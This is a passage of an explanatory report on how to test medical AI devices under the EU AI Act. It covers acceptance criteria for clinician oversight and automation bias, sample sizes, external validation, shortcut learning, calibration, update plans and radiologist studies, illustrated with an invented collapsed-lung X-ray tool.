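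The design requirement states what the device must do about the hazard. For example, an image without a flag must carry the words "No flag: read as usual", and never a green tick or the word "normal". An inspector can confirm this in minutes, but the designer is still only guessing that the label will keep doctors examining unflagged images.

The acceptance criterion, fixed before the test, is the result that shows whether the guess was right. One way to set it is to start from the harm. A hospital takes 10,000 of these X-rays a year, and 2% of them, or 200, show a collapsed lung. At 90% sensitivity, the tool misses 20. If doctors reading those 20 images would find 14 of the collapsed lungs without the tool, but only 10 when the tool is running and shows no flag, over-reliance causes four missed diagnoses a year.

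The manufacturer takes clinical advice and decides that it can tolerate one such patient a year in a hospital of this size. One in 20 is 5%, so the criterion is that on images where the tool misses a collapsed lung, the doctors' detection rate with the tool must be no more than 5 percentage points lower than without it.

A tool could fail this criterion and still do more good than harm. If doctors working alone would miss 20 of the 180 collapsed lungs that the tool flags, but only 5 with its help, the tool helps 15 patients and harms 4. Regulators should consider this clinical benefit, but it is weak evidence of oversight, because a sufficiently accurate model could benefit patients overall however little attention doctors paid. The manufacturer should report both figures.

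The choice of margin largely determines the size of the test. For a simple comparison of two detection rates, the number of readings needed in each condition is roughly

n = 7.84 × 2p(1 − p) ÷ d²

where p is the expected detection rate and d is the margin. The figure 7.84 reflects a common choice of error rates: a 2.5% chance of passing a tool that is exactly at the limit, and an 80% chance of passing one that makes no difference to doctors. With p = 0.7 and d = 0.05, n is about 1,317. Thirty doctors who each read 44 missed cases with the tool, and as many without it, would be just enough. With a margin of 10 points, n falls to about 329.

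The formula treats every reading as independent, but readings by the same doctor are not. A real study would need a calculation that accounts for this, and possibly more readings. The manufacturer should also choose the margin before it sees the budget, because doubling the margin cuts the study to a quarter of its size.

The test is a seeded-error test, in which doctors read a set of images that includes known mistakes by the tool. The evidence is a protocol dated before the study, the software version, and the results for each doctor and image, including any the manufacturer excluded.

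In *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act*, Khan and Saeed (2026) propose a similar chain for medical AI that links each legal duty to a document an assessor can inspect. They acknowledge that they have not validated the framework empirically. The chain's main attraction is that an assessor can follow it in both directions to find hazards with no linked result, or results with no linked hazard.

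### The five abilities as requirements

Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA (2025), has published a non-binding guide that suggests measures for each point of Article 14(4). For most points, these are training, governance and clear information. For automation bias, the guide recommends a "forced error" mode, which the manufacturer builds in and the hospital uses before launch and in training. In the guide's example, an insulin pump proposes an unsuitable dose, and the doctor must notice the error, mark the dose as wrong and enter the right one.

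This test measures more than a checklist can, but AESIA gives no pass mark, so a hospital where doctors catch half the forced errors would not know whether that rate is acceptable.

For the collapsed-lung tool, the five points might become the following requirements.

| Point | Version that nobody can fail | Testable version |
|---|---|---|
| (a) Understand and monitor | Users understand the tool's limitations | Shown 12 cases, including a child and a side-view image, at least 90% of doctors pick out every case that the instructions exclude |
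| (b) Over-reliance | Users are aware of automation bias | Where the tool misses a collapsed lung, doctors' detection rate is at most 5 percentage points lower than without the tool |
| (c) Interpret the output | The output is easy to interpret | Shown 10 sample screens, at least 90% of doctors state correctly what each one means, including that "no flag" does not rule out a collapsed lung |
| (d) Disregard or override | The clinician has the final say | Rejecting a flag takes no more clicks than accepting it, and one click returns the queue to order of arrival |
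| (e) Stop | Users can stop the tool | Within 10 seconds of a stop command, flags cease, the queue returns to order of arrival and every screen shows that the tool is off |

The testable version of (b) measures what doctors do, which fits the broader reading of Article 14. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) notes that the Act requires providers to enable awareness of automation bias, so a quiz might be enough on the narrower reading.

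Percentages in a requirement also need a sample size. If 18 of 20 doctors pass, the observed rate is 90%, but the true rate among all doctors could plausibly be between about 68% and 99%. The requirement for (a) should say how many doctors take part, and whether the 90% applies to the observed rate or to the lower end of that range.

### Four ways to settle a requirement

An assessor can sort requirements by the cheapest kind of evidence that would settle them.

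| What settles it | Examples for the collapsed-lung tool |
|---|---|
| Inspecting a document or the interface | The instructions limit use to adults; no unflagged image carries the word "normal"; rejecting a flag takes no more clicks than accepting it |
| A bench test on data | Sensitivity is at least 90% on images without a chest drain; the software refuses side views; the stop command works within 10 seconds |
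| A study with users | Doctors recognise excluded cases, interpret the screens correctly and still find collapsed lungs that the tool misses |
| Observation in use | Doctors are still finding missed cases after a year; unflagged patients do not wait much longer than before; staff switch the tool off when it malfunctions |

One duty can fall into all four groups. For example, an inspector can see that a stop command exists, and an engineer can time it. A simulation can test whether doctors recognise when they should use it, but only observation on the ward can show whether they use it during a busy night shift.

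A design change can sometimes make a requirement cheaper to verify. If the tool relies on doctors to notice that a patient is a child, the manufacturer needs a study to show that they do. If the software reads the patient's age from the image file and blocks the analysis for children, a bench test is enough. The change also makes the device safer and follows ISO 14971, the risk management standard for medical devices, which prefers safe design to warnings and training. Over-reliance is harder to prevent through design, because people have a reason to stop checking any tool that is usually right.

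### Why some requirements need users or time

One difficulty is that nobody has agreed how much over-reliance is too much. The 5-point margin came from a decision to tolerate one missed patient a year. Another manufacturer could tolerate three, set a 15-point margin and defend it in the same way. Hospital size matters too, because five points means one missed patient a year in the invented hospital but ten in a network that takes ten times as many X-rays.

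Testers may also have no reliable answer to score against. Radiologists can disagree about whether a faint line at the edge of the lung is a small collapse or a fold of skin. A CT scan would usually settle it, but most of these patients never have one, and a study limited to those who did would contain an unusual mix of cases. The problem is worse for fairness requirements because, as Langer and colleagues note, fairness has several definitions that a system cannot satisfy all at once.

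Results also depend on the setting. Radiologists in a quiet room who know they are being scored will probably catch more errors than a junior doctor with six patients waiting. A requirement should therefore name the users, their workload and the time they have for each image. Even then, the result can be applied confidently only to hospitals with conditions similar to the study's.

Awareness and understanding are states of mind, so assessors have to infer them from behaviour and can get this wrong. A doctor who rejects nine out of ten false flags may seem vigilant, but if they also reject eight out of ten correct flags, they are more likely to be ignoring the tool. Any requirement that users catch the device's errors therefore also needs a requirement that they accept its correct outputs.

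Some behaviour appears only after months of use, as doctors get used to the tool. A hospital cannot simply repeat the seeded-error test on live patients. AESIA restricts its forced-error mode to test environments because a deliberate error during real use could lead to a real mistake. The hospital has to wait for genuine errors, which are rare. The invented tool misses about ten collapsed lungs in six months. If doctors find five of those ten instead of the seven expected from the study, the difference could easily be due to chance.

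### What one team found when it tried

Researchers have some experience applying the AI Act to real products. In July 2023, the University of St. Gallen held a competition in which twelve teams assessed four AI applications against the European Parliament's draft of the Act. In *Software Systems Compliance with the AI Act*, Scantamburlo, Falcarin and colleagues (2024) describe how their team of lawyers, computer scientists and ethicists made its assessments. The team had prepared for six months and tried its method on a real product before the competition.

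They had particular trouble with explainability. They found that practitioners still had a vague idea of what an explanation is, and that its validity sometimes depended on individual perception. They called for a more precise definition, written with compliance in mind, so that developers could measure explainability like any other software quality. They also warned that testing a complex system only through its inputs and outputs makes defects hard to find.

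For high-risk systems, the team rated each area, including human oversight, from 1 ("not initiated") to 5 ("completed"). The scale measures how far a company has got with its compliance process, so a company could score 5 for oversight without anyone having checked whether its overseers catch errors.

The team had little choice, because it had only a 30-minute presentation and about 15 minutes of questions for each application, plus brief documents for some. This was also just one team working with an early draft of the law, and the companies came from sectors such as telecommunications and transport. A notified body has much more time and access, but it will face the same vague terms unless the standards define them.

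### What the technical standards settle

According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, harmonised standards translate legal requirements into technical specifications. Once the Commission cites such a standard in the EU's Official Journal, authorities presume that a manufacturer who follows it complies with the legal requirements it covers. CEN and CENELEC, two European standards bodies, are writing the harmonised standards for the AI Act.

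| Standard | Subject | Status | Numerical threshold for oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 14971 | Risk management for medical devices | Published 2019 | None |
| IEC 62366-1 | Usability of medical devices | Published 2015, amended 2020 | None |
| EN 18286 | Quality management under the AI Act | Published 2026 | None |
| prEN 18228 | AI risk management | Draft, out for comment since May 2026 | Not settled |
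| prEN 18229-3 | Human oversight of AI | Draft, published for comment in August 2026 | Not settled; includes a clause on testing for automation bias |
| ISO/IEC 42105 | Guidance on human oversight of AI | Final draft in mid-2026 | Guidance only |

No published standard in the table gives a number for acceptable oversight, but the two older ones are still useful. ISO 14971 requires manufacturers to set their own criteria for acceptable risk and to verify that each safety measure is in place and works. Under this standard, an assessor can already ask for evidence that the "read as usual" label changes what doctors do.

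IEC 62366-1 requires manufacturers to identify situations in which a user's mistake could cause harm, and to evaluate the finished interface with representative users. A seeded-error test could form part of that evaluation, but the usual usability test is too small for it. The FDA's 2016 guidance on human factors suggests at least 15 participants per user group, which is often enough to reveal a confusing button. If 15 doctors each read ten missed cases, the study would yield 150 readings in each condition, fewer than the 1,317 needed for the 5-point margin.

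Of the new European standards, EN 18286 is the furthest along. Digital Policy Alert's *Harmonised standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2026) gives 14 October 2026 as the date the standard entered into force. EN 18286 covers how a company organises its work, so a manufacturer could follow it fully and still have a device whose errors nobody catches. In July 2026, Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026) listed the drafts on risk management, logging, transparency, human oversight and cybersecurity as still in development.

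It also listed ISO/IEC 42105 as unfinished, and ISO had the document at the final-draft stage. Once published, it will offer organisations of all types guidance on human control and monitoring, but guidance contains recommendations, so a manufacturer cannot fail it.

The most relevant draft is prEN 18229-3. Its table of contents, reproduced in DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), lists clauses on reaction time, overload, and separate functions to disregard, override and reverse an output. It also lists "Testing for automation bias", which suggests that the drafters regard over-reliance as something to measure. But that clause shares a page with four other headings, so it can hardly contain a detailed method. BSI's *AI trustworthiness framework* describes the draft as "not specific to any particular sector", so the draft is unlikely to set a clinical pass mark.

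The German comment period on the draft oversight standard closed on 7 October 2026. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) allows drafts of its AI standards to skip the final vote if the consultation goes well, and defers any comments to the next version. If the oversight draft skips the vote, a hospital or manufacturer that asked for a more precise test of automation bias will have to wait for that version.

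## Testing accuracy and technical robustness

Robustness is easier to measure than explainability or human oversight. An engineer can run a model on 10,000 stored X-rays overnight, compare its outputs with doctors' diagnoses, and repeat the test without involving patients. Most of the difficulties come from the data. Stored diagnoses may be wrong, dangerous cases may be too rare to test performance reliably, and the stored images cannot include any from scanners a hospital buys later.

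### Data from other hospitals

A model can learn peculiarities of the hospitals that supplied its training images, so the test images should come from other hospitals. The FDA's draft guidance *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025) recommends test data from sites not used in development, and suggests at least three in different parts of the United States. Manufacturers should also keep the test data away from the developers, who could otherwise adjust the model until it passed.

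AI models usually perform worse on external data. *Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology* reviewed six studies and found that performance dropped in all of them. In one study, specificity fell from 94% to 70% when researchers tested the model on older trauma patients. *Diagnostic performance and clinical applications of artificial intelligence for intracranial bleeding detection* reports that commercial tools for detecting brain bleeds lost about 8 percentage points of sensitivity between validation and clinical use.

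Many studies report the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen ill patient a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. Epic, a supplier of hospital record systems, reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83 for its original sepsis predictor. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* reports a pooled AUC of 0.65 from outside studies covering more than 900,000 patients.

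Epic has since replaced the model. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) reports AUCs of 0.82 to 0.92 for the new version across 227,091 hospital visits at four American health systems, higher than the old version's at every site. However, catching 60% of sepsis cases required an alert threshold of 14 out of 100 at one site and 37 at another, even though each site had tuned the model on its own records. A hospital that copied another's threshold could miss many more patients than it expected, or get many more alerts.

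### How many patients a claim needs

Suppose the collapsed-lung tool must find at least 90% of collapsed lungs, and its manufacturer expects it to find 95%. To show this convincingly, the manufacturer wants to estimate sensitivity to within 3 percentage points. The number of patients with a collapsed lung that it needs is roughly

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) ÷ d² = 1.96² × 0.95 × 0.05 ÷ 0.03² ≈ 203

where p is the expected sensitivity and d is the margin. The figure 1.96 corresponds to a 95% confidence interval, a range calculated so that it would contain the true value in about 95 of 100 such studies.

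If 2% of patients have a collapsed lung, finding 203 cases takes about 10,150 consecutive patients, or slightly more than a year of X-rays at the invented hospital. That is feasible for one overall figure, but claims about groups of patients require far more patients. The table assumes that the condition is equally common in every group and uses a more exact formula for the intervals because the simple one fails with small numbers.

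| Group's share of patients | Collapsed lungs in the study | Found by the tool | 95% confidence interval | Consecutive patients needed for a 3-point margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 203 | 193 | 91–97% | 10,150 |
| 50% | 102 | 97 | 89–98% | 20,300 |
| 10% | 20 | 19 | 76–99% | 101,500 |
| 2.5% | 5 | 5 | 57–100% | 406,000 |

A manufacturer could truthfully report that the tool found every collapsed lung in the smallest group, even if its actual sensitivity there were 60%. An assessor should therefore ask for the number of positive cases in each group before looking at the percentages.

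Real studies have the same problem. Basar, Seker and colleagues (2026), in *Default-threshold operating-point validation of a commercial chest radiograph AI system*, tested a CE-marked product on 940 patients at four hospitals in Turkey and Bulgaria. The product detected 19 of 21 collapsed lungs, a sensitivity of 90% with an interval from 71% to 97%. Seventeen of the 21 cases came from one hospital and the others contributed three, one and none, so for collapsed lungs this was close to a single-hospital study.

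Even a very large study can leave a device's accuracy in small groups uncertain. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (Kelly, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) tested Google's mammography system on 115,973 British women, of whom 1,132 were of mixed ethnicity. In that group, the system's sensitivity was 4.8 points below that of the first human reader, but the interval around this estimate ranged from 16 points below to no difference.

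The FDA draft partly allows for this limit. A manufacturer that makes a specific claim about a group needs enough cases to support it statistically, while other groups need only "reasonable numbers". Manufacturers can also add positive cases from archives, which is much cheaper than waiting for new ones. But archived cases may be more obvious than those seen in routine care, and a test set with added positives cannot directly show what share of flags would be correct in practice.

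### Scanners and shifting thresholds

Results need to be split by equipment as well as by patient group. *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices* (Blum, Morant and colleagues, 2026) reports on a commercial program run on 22,673 past screening examinations from six Swiss sites, which used three models of machine. The program scores each examination from 0 to 100. With the same threshold of 23 for all machines, it flagged 90.5% of cancers on images from the Siemens and GE machines but only 65.7% on those from the Philips machine.

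The Philips figure is based on 35 cancers, so its interval is wide, from 48% to 81%, but the training data may explain the result. An executive of the company that makes the program told the researchers that most of the training images came from Siemens, GE and Hologic machines. Lowering the threshold to 16 for Philips images raised sensitivity to 77.1%, but this may be optimistic because the researchers chose and evaluated the threshold on the same data. The study also simulated the program deciding alone, whereas in practice it assists a radiologist.

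Performance can also change over time. Kelly and colleagues set the threshold for Google's system using data from 2016, then ran it silently at 12 London screening sites in 2023. It flagged 11.3% of women in one screening service and 12.3% in the other, while the first human readers recalled 3.8% and 5.3%. After about two weeks the team raised the threshold, and the system's rates fell to 6.7% and 10%.

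The AUC was 0.98 in both the older data and the 2023 deployment. The system still ranked women well, but the old threshold was at the wrong point in the ranking. A manufacturer that reports only the AUC can miss a change that would double a clinic's workload, so test reports should give sensitivity and specificity at the threshold hospitals will use.

### A model that performed best on treated patients

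Shortcut learning occurs when a model relies on a feature that accompanies a disease in the training data but is not a sign of the disease itself. Such a model can score well until it is used on patients who lack that feature.

In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019) examined a model trained on a public collection of 112,120 chest X-rays. Its AUC for detecting collapsed lungs was 0.87, in line with published results. A radiologist reviewed the errors and noticed that many of the missed patients had no chest drain, the tube that doctors insert to treat a collapsed lung.

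A radiologist labelled every collapsed lung in the test set by whether a drain was visible. The model's AUC was 0.94 for patients with drains and 0.77 for those without, so it did worst on untreated patients, who are the ones in danger. The overall AUC concealed this because about 80% of the collapsed lungs were already being treated with a drain.

Patients with drains may also have had larger collapses, so the comparison does not prove that the drain alone caused the gap. Digitally removing the drain from an image and checking whether the score falls would be a more direct test. *Clinically focused multi-cohort benchmarking as a tool for external validation* later found the same pattern in a model of the same design.

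Newer products do not necessarily have the same fault. In *Performance of an artificial intelligence–based software in detecting pneumothorax*, Nakamura, Wada and colleagues (2026) tested a commercial program on X-rays of patients lying on their backs. It detected collapsed lungs at almost the same rate with a drain (34 of 50) as without one (42 of 64). Sensitivity varied much more with the size of the collapse, from 97% for large ones to 45% for small ones.

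Drains were hard to spot as a cause because nobody had recorded them. *Beyond Metadata* (2026) points out that imaging models sometimes fail in groups of patients that developers cannot identify from the information they have. A table of results by age and sex would not have revealed the problem.

Oakden-Rayner and colleagues describe three ways to look for such groups. Experts can label likely subgroups in advance, a clinician can review the errors for patterns, or software can group cases that the model represents similarly and compare their error rates. The software method worked fairly well here, producing a high-error group in which 17% of patients had drains and a low-error group in which 84% did. But it failed to separate the known subgroups in a set of bone X-rays. Reviewing the errors seems the most worthwhile of the three, since it takes a radiologist a few days and can reveal causes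 that nobody thought to list.

### Degraded and altered inputs

A perturbation test changes an input in a controlled way and measures how the output responds. For an X-ray tool, engineers might darken the image, rotate it or add noise in steps, and record the point at which sensitivity falls below 90%. For a deterioration predictor, they might delete the latest blood results, delay the feed by an hour or enter a temperature in Fahrenheit.

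These tests take little extra work, because the correct diagnosis is the same before and after the change. But digital changes can imitate real ones poorly. In the study by Nakamura and colleagues, the program found 7 of 15 collapsed lungs when the patient's body was turned on the bed, and 69 of 99 when it was not. Rotating the image file would not reproduce this, because turning the body changes how the ribs, heart and lungs overlap. A manufacturer should therefore also collect real images of poor quality. Adding random noise is also a poor test of resistance to deliberate attacks, in which someone searches for a small change that fools the model.

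Many devices filter out images that they classify as poor quality, which can make accuracy look better than it is. Suppose the collapsed-lung tool rejects 15 of the 203 positive images and finds 179 of the remaining 188. Its reported sensitivity is 95%. If the rejected images count as misses, it is 88%, below the required 90%. The FDA draft recommends this worst-case calculation, along with a check on whether the filter is discarding difficult cases rather than bad images.

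### Calibration of stated confidence

A model is well calibrated if its stated probabilities match how often the outcome occurs. Of the patients to whom it gives a 20% risk of deterioration, about 20% should deteriorate. A model can rank patients well and still be poorly calibrated, because halving every probability would not change its AUC, which measures only ranking.

To measure calibration, testers sort patients into bands by predicted risk and compare the average prediction in each band with the observed rate. A common summary is the expected calibration error:

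ECE = Σ (n_b ÷ N) × |o_b − p_b|

Here n_b is the number of patients in band b, N is the total number of patients, o_b is the share of patients in the band who deteriorated, and p_b is the band's average predicted risk. The table shows an invented test with 1,000 patients.

| Patients in band | Average predicted risk | Share who deteriorated | Contribution to ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 800 | 2% | 2% | 0 |
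| 150 | 10% | 6% | 0.6 points |
| 50 | 40% | 20% | 1.0 point |

The total is only 1.6 percentage points, but the 50 patients with the highest predictions had half the risk that the program stated, and they are the ones whose scores would prompt a doctor to see them. A low-risk majority can hide this kind of error, so an acceptance criterion should apply to each risk band, particularly those near the alert threshold.

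An outside tester needs the model's underlying scores to assess its calibration. Basar and colleagues could not assess it because they had only yes-or-no outputs. A hospital or notified body that wants an independent check should secure access to the scores before it agrees to a test.

### Inputs outside the intended purpose

The collapsed-lung tool is for frontal chest X-rays of adults, so it should reject a child's X-ray or a side view. The test needs to count both the unsuitable images the tool rejects and the suitable ones it rejects by mistake, because a tool that rejected every image would score perfectly on the first count.

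Checking the patient's age in the image file is easier than recognising an input that fits the device's written purpose but differs from its training data, such as an image showing an unfamiliar implant. The Philips mammograms may be an example. Their median score was 3, compared with 10 for Siemens images. A radiologist who saw a 3 could easily have been reassured about the patient, even though the score partly reflected the mammography machine.

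*From model failure to system harm* recommends defining in advance how a system handles inputs outside validated conditions, including when it should withhold a result. Testers can check that rule against the unusual inputs they think of, but this gives only limited confidence about inputs they did not anticipate.

### Repeatability

Repeatability means getting closely matching results from repeated measurements under the same conditions. Reproducibility means getting closely matching results when conditions change, such as the operator or machine. Testing either one does not require knowing the correct diagnosis, so unreliable labels are not a problem. However, these tests cannot detect a device that gives the same wrong answer every time.

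Most image-analysis programs should return an identical result for an identical file, which engineers can confirm in minutes. A more useful test is whether the program returns the same result for two X-rays of the same patient taken minutes apart. Doctors cannot ethically expose patients to extra radiation just for this test, so testers may have to use physical models of the body or pairs of images that patients needed anyway.

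Programs that generate text may give a different answer each time. If a program omits a patient's allergy from one summary in 50, ten runs on that patient have only an 18% chance of revealing the fault. A 95% chance requires about 149 runs. Running each case once can still provide an estimate of the average error rate across many patients, but it provides little information about the reliability of any one summary.

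### When the reference diagnosis is uncertain

All accuracy figures depend on a reference standard, the best available account of which patients have the disease. If 5 of every 100 cases labelled as collapsed lungs are actually skin folds, a tool that never makes a mistake will appear to have 95% sensitivity. Differences of one or two percentage points between products may therefore be due more to labelling errors than to the models' performance.

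The definition of a case can matter even more. Kelly and colleagues found that Google's system had a sensitivity of 54% when they counted every cancer diagnosed within 39 months of the scan, and 91% when they counted only cancers found by the screening itself. Both figures are correct, but a hospital would be misled if it compared one product's sensitivity under the first definition with another's under the second.

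Basar and colleagues used CT scans to confirm each finding, then asked radiologists whether it was visible on the X-ray, and counted only visible findings as positive. This is fair to the software, since no reader can report what an image does not show. But the radiologists agreed on each answer together, so how often they would have disagreed on their own is unknown. The study also covered only patients who had a CT scan, so its mix of cases was unusual.

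In its draft, the FDA asks manufacturers to report how many clinicians set the reference standard, what they saw, how much they disagreed and how they resolved disagreements. A manufacturer could also recalculate its results, counting the disputed cases first in the device's favour and then against it. If the device passes only when those cases count in its favour, the assessor should treat the result as unproven.

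### Updates and change plans

Test results apply to one version of a device. In the United States, a manufacturer with an authorised "predetermined change control plan", such as UpDoc's, can make the changes listed in the plan without a new application for each. Yoo, in a law-firm summary of the FDA's final guidance from August 2025, lists the plan's three parts: a description of the planned changes, a protocol for developing and testing them, and an assessment of their effect on safety and effectiveness. Similarly, under the AI Act, changes that the original assessment covered do not count as substantial modifications.

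If the protocol requires only 90% sensitivity, a device that starts at 95% could get slightly worse with every update and still pass. A better protocol would also require each version to perform about as well as the one it replaces, overall and in the important patient groups.

Reusing the same test data for successive versions also makes it more likely that one passes by chance. Suppose a version exactly at the limit has a 2.5% chance of passing. If a manufacturer tries ten such versions and their results are independent, the chance that at least one passes is about 22%. The plan should therefore limit the number of attempts and specify when the manufacturer must collect new test data.

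*High Time for Pathology AI* recommends assessing the impact of any change to the scanner, workflow, software or model, repeating the validation where necessary, and keeping a way to return to the previous version.

| Change | What to retest |
|---|---|
| The manufacturer retrains the model | All the tests above, plus a list of cases that the old version got right and the new one gets wrong |
| The manufacturer moves the alert threshold | Sensitivity, specificity and number of alerts, overall and by group |
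| The manufacturer adds a scanner or patient group | Accuracy and calibration, with enough positive cases from that scanner or group |
| A supplier alters the underlying general-purpose model | The same as for retraining |
| The hospital replaces a scanner or upgrades its software | Threshold and calibration on images from the new set-up |
| The manufacturer changes the wording or layout of the screen | Users' understanding, and a quick check that the outputs are unchanged |

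Change plans cover what the manufacturer does, but some changes come from elsewhere. Khan and Saeed note that the company behind a general-purpose model can change a device's clinical behaviour by altering the model, without the hospital doing anything. Scanner upgrades can have the same effect. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* describes a British screening programme in which 48.3% of women were recalled at the supplier's threshold. Local adjustment reduced the rate to 13.0%, but it roughly tripled after a software upgrade on the mammography machines. Only local monitoring is likely to catch such a change quickly.

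### What a device can get wrong after passing every test

A device can meet all these requirements and still mislead the people who use it. Basar and colleagues tested a product with a specificity of 98% for collapsed lungs, yet 21 of its 40 flags were false because the condition was rare. A doctor who takes "98%" to mean that a flag is almost certainly right has misunderstood an accurate figure, and further tests on stored images would not reveal that misunderstanding.

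The display can also mislead doctors. The program in the study by Nakamura and colleagues marks lung nodules, areas of dense lung and collapsed lungs with the same kind of coloured heat map, which does not name the finding. A test on stored images could count a patch of colour over a collapsed lung as a correct detection, even if a doctor looking at the same patch decides that the patient has pneumonia.

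## Testing whether clinicians catch the device's errors

A doctor may fail to stop a wrong output from harming a patient because they had no means of intervening, did not know the output was wrong, were too tired to look properly, or had a reason to keep quiet. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) defines effective oversight by four conditions, each of which addresses one of these failures.

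| Condition | Meaning | How it could fail with the collapsed-lung tool |
|---|---|---|
| Causal power | The overseer can change what the system does or what follows from it | The doctor rejects a flag, but the patient stays at the top of the queue |
| Epistemic access | The overseer knows enough to see a problem and choose a response | The doctor does not know that the tool often misses small collapses |
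| Self-control | The overseer can decide on an action and carry it out | Ten hours into a shift, the doctor's attention drifts |
| Fitting intentions | The overseer wants to reduce the risk | Each rejected flag requires a written report, so the doctor lets doubtful ones stand |

An assessor can check causal power by rejecting a few outputs on a test system and tracking what happens. The other conditions can be assessed only by observing what people do. A seeded-error test measures the combined effect of all four conditions, so a poor result shows that oversight is failing but not why. The table can then help find the cause. Sterz and colleagues treat effectiveness as a matter of degree and do not specify how much is enough.

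### The objection that oversight rules protect bad systems

Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, doubts that people usually meet such conditions. Green reviewed 41 policies on government use of algorithms and found that they rest on the assumption that people can oversee algorithms effectively, although most research suggests that people cannot do so reliably. The policies may even do harm, because an agency can defend a flawed algorithm by pointing to the official who makes the final decision, and then blame that official when something goes wrong.

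This could happen in medicine. For example, an X-ray tool might miss one collapsed lung in ten, and its manufacturer might write in the risk file that a doctor reads every image. On paper, the doctor's reading deals with the hazard. If the doctor also overlooks a collapse that the tool missed, the hospital investigates the doctor.

Green would keep human oversight, but an agency would have to publish evidence that people can oversee the algorithm and that it improves their decisions, and could use the algorithm only after public review. This burden of proof carries over well to medical devices, though public votes on individual X-ray tools seem unrealistic. A notified body could refuse to count "a doctor reads every image" as a safety measure until the manufacturer shows how many errors doctors catch. The EU's data protection supervisor also judges oversight by its results, calling it effective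 if it has a "tangible, positive impact on outcomes" (EDPS, 2025).

A strict version of this rule could delay useful devices, since there is no evidence of how well clinicians oversee a device until they have used it. A study before sale would largely solve that problem, provided it measures whether clinicians catch the device's errors.

### Telling good judgement from general suspicion

The test also has to count the correct outputs that clinicians reject. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) proposes combining the two counts using signal detection theory, which psychologists use to separate how well people can tell two things apart from how readily they report one of them.

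Suppose clinicians judge 500 outputs, of which the testers know that 100 are wrong.

| | Output wrong | Output correct |
|---|---|---|
| Clinician rejects it | 60 (hits) | 40 (false alarms) |
| Clinician accepts it | 40 (misses) | 360 (correct acceptances) |
| Total | 100 | 400 |

The hit rate is 0.60 and the false-alarm rate is 0.10. The theory assumes that each output gives the clinician some impression that it might be wrong. Wrong outputs give a stronger impression on average, but the two sets of impressions overlap, each spread out in a bell curve. The clinician rejects an output when the impression passes a personal threshold. The distance between the centres of the two curves, measured in standard deviations, is called d′ ("d-prime"):

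d′ = z(0.60) − z(0.10) ≈ 0.25 − (−1.28) ≈ 1.53

Here z converts a proportion into a position on the bell curve, with z(0.50) = 0. A d′ of 0 means that the clinicians cannot tell wrong outputs from correct ones at all. The threshold has its own measure:

c = −½ × [z(0.60) + z(0.10)] ≈ 0.51

A positive c means that the clinicians lean towards accepting.

Suppose the clinicians then take a course on automation bias and afterwards reject 80 of the 100 wrong outputs. If they also reject 98 of the 400 correct ones, d′ is still 1.53, and the course has only made them more suspicious. If they still reject just 40 correct outputs, d′ has risen to 2.12, and they have become better at spotting errors. The hit rate is 80% in both cases, so a test that reported only the hit rate could not distinguish them.

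Benk and Miller (2026) use the same distinction to judge how screen design affects oversight. *Keeping an Eye on AI* also treats monitoring as signal detection, and one of its preconditions is that overseers can detect the relevant cues. When the tool raises a false flag, the doctor has an outlined area to examine. When it misses a collapsed lung, the screen shows no cue, and the only evidence is in the X-ray. A manufacturer should therefore calculate d′ separately for false flags and missed cases.

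The hit rate of 60% is also less certain than it looks. With 100 wrong outputs, its 95% confidence interval runs from about 50% to 69%, even before testers allow for the similarity between one clinician's judgements. If ten clinicians judged ten wrong outputs each, testers can estimate the effect of this similarity with

1 + (m − 1) × ρ

where m is the number of judgements per clinician and ρ is how strongly one clinician's judgements resemble each other. With ρ = 0.1, the result is 1.9, so the 100 judgements contain about as much information as 53 independent ones. The interval widens to about 47% to 72%, and a manufacturer could not honestly say whether its users catch most errors.

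### What radiologists did with wrong advice

*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) describes the best-known experiment on radiologists. In it, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms, each with a suggested category on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. The radiologists believed the suggestions came from an AI system. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

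| Radiologists | Rated correctly when the suggestion was correct | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The gap is large, but the radiologists saw a suggestion with every image, so the experiment cannot show how many of the 12 images they would have rated correctly without one. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI and clinical reasoning, also cautions against applying the figures to practice, since the system was simulated.

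A team led by Yan Chen at the University of Nottingham included the missing comparison in a 2026 pilot study. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that ten readers interpreted mammograms unaided and then, six weeks later, with a commercial tool. The final analysis covered 60 cases. For the 14 cancers that the tool missed, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% unaided to 39% with the tool. This drop of 32 percentage points exceeds the 5 that the acceptance criterion for the collapsed-lung tool allows in such cases. However, all ten readers did the unaided round first, so the study can't separate the effect of the AI from that of anything else that changed over the six weeks.

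Eye-tracking cameras recorded slightly fewer fixations per second in these cases (0.44 against 0.47), and the fixations were slightly shorter. These differences seem too small to explain the whole drop. Some readers may have looked directly at a cancer and dismissed it because the tool had not marked it.

Even in the 14 healthy cases that the tool wrongly flagged, the readers' specificity rose from 21% without the tool to 39% with it. In one example, six of the ten readers marked a healthy woman for recall when they worked alone, but only two did with the tool, which gave its three marks scores of 35%, 35% and 10%. The low scores may have reassured them.

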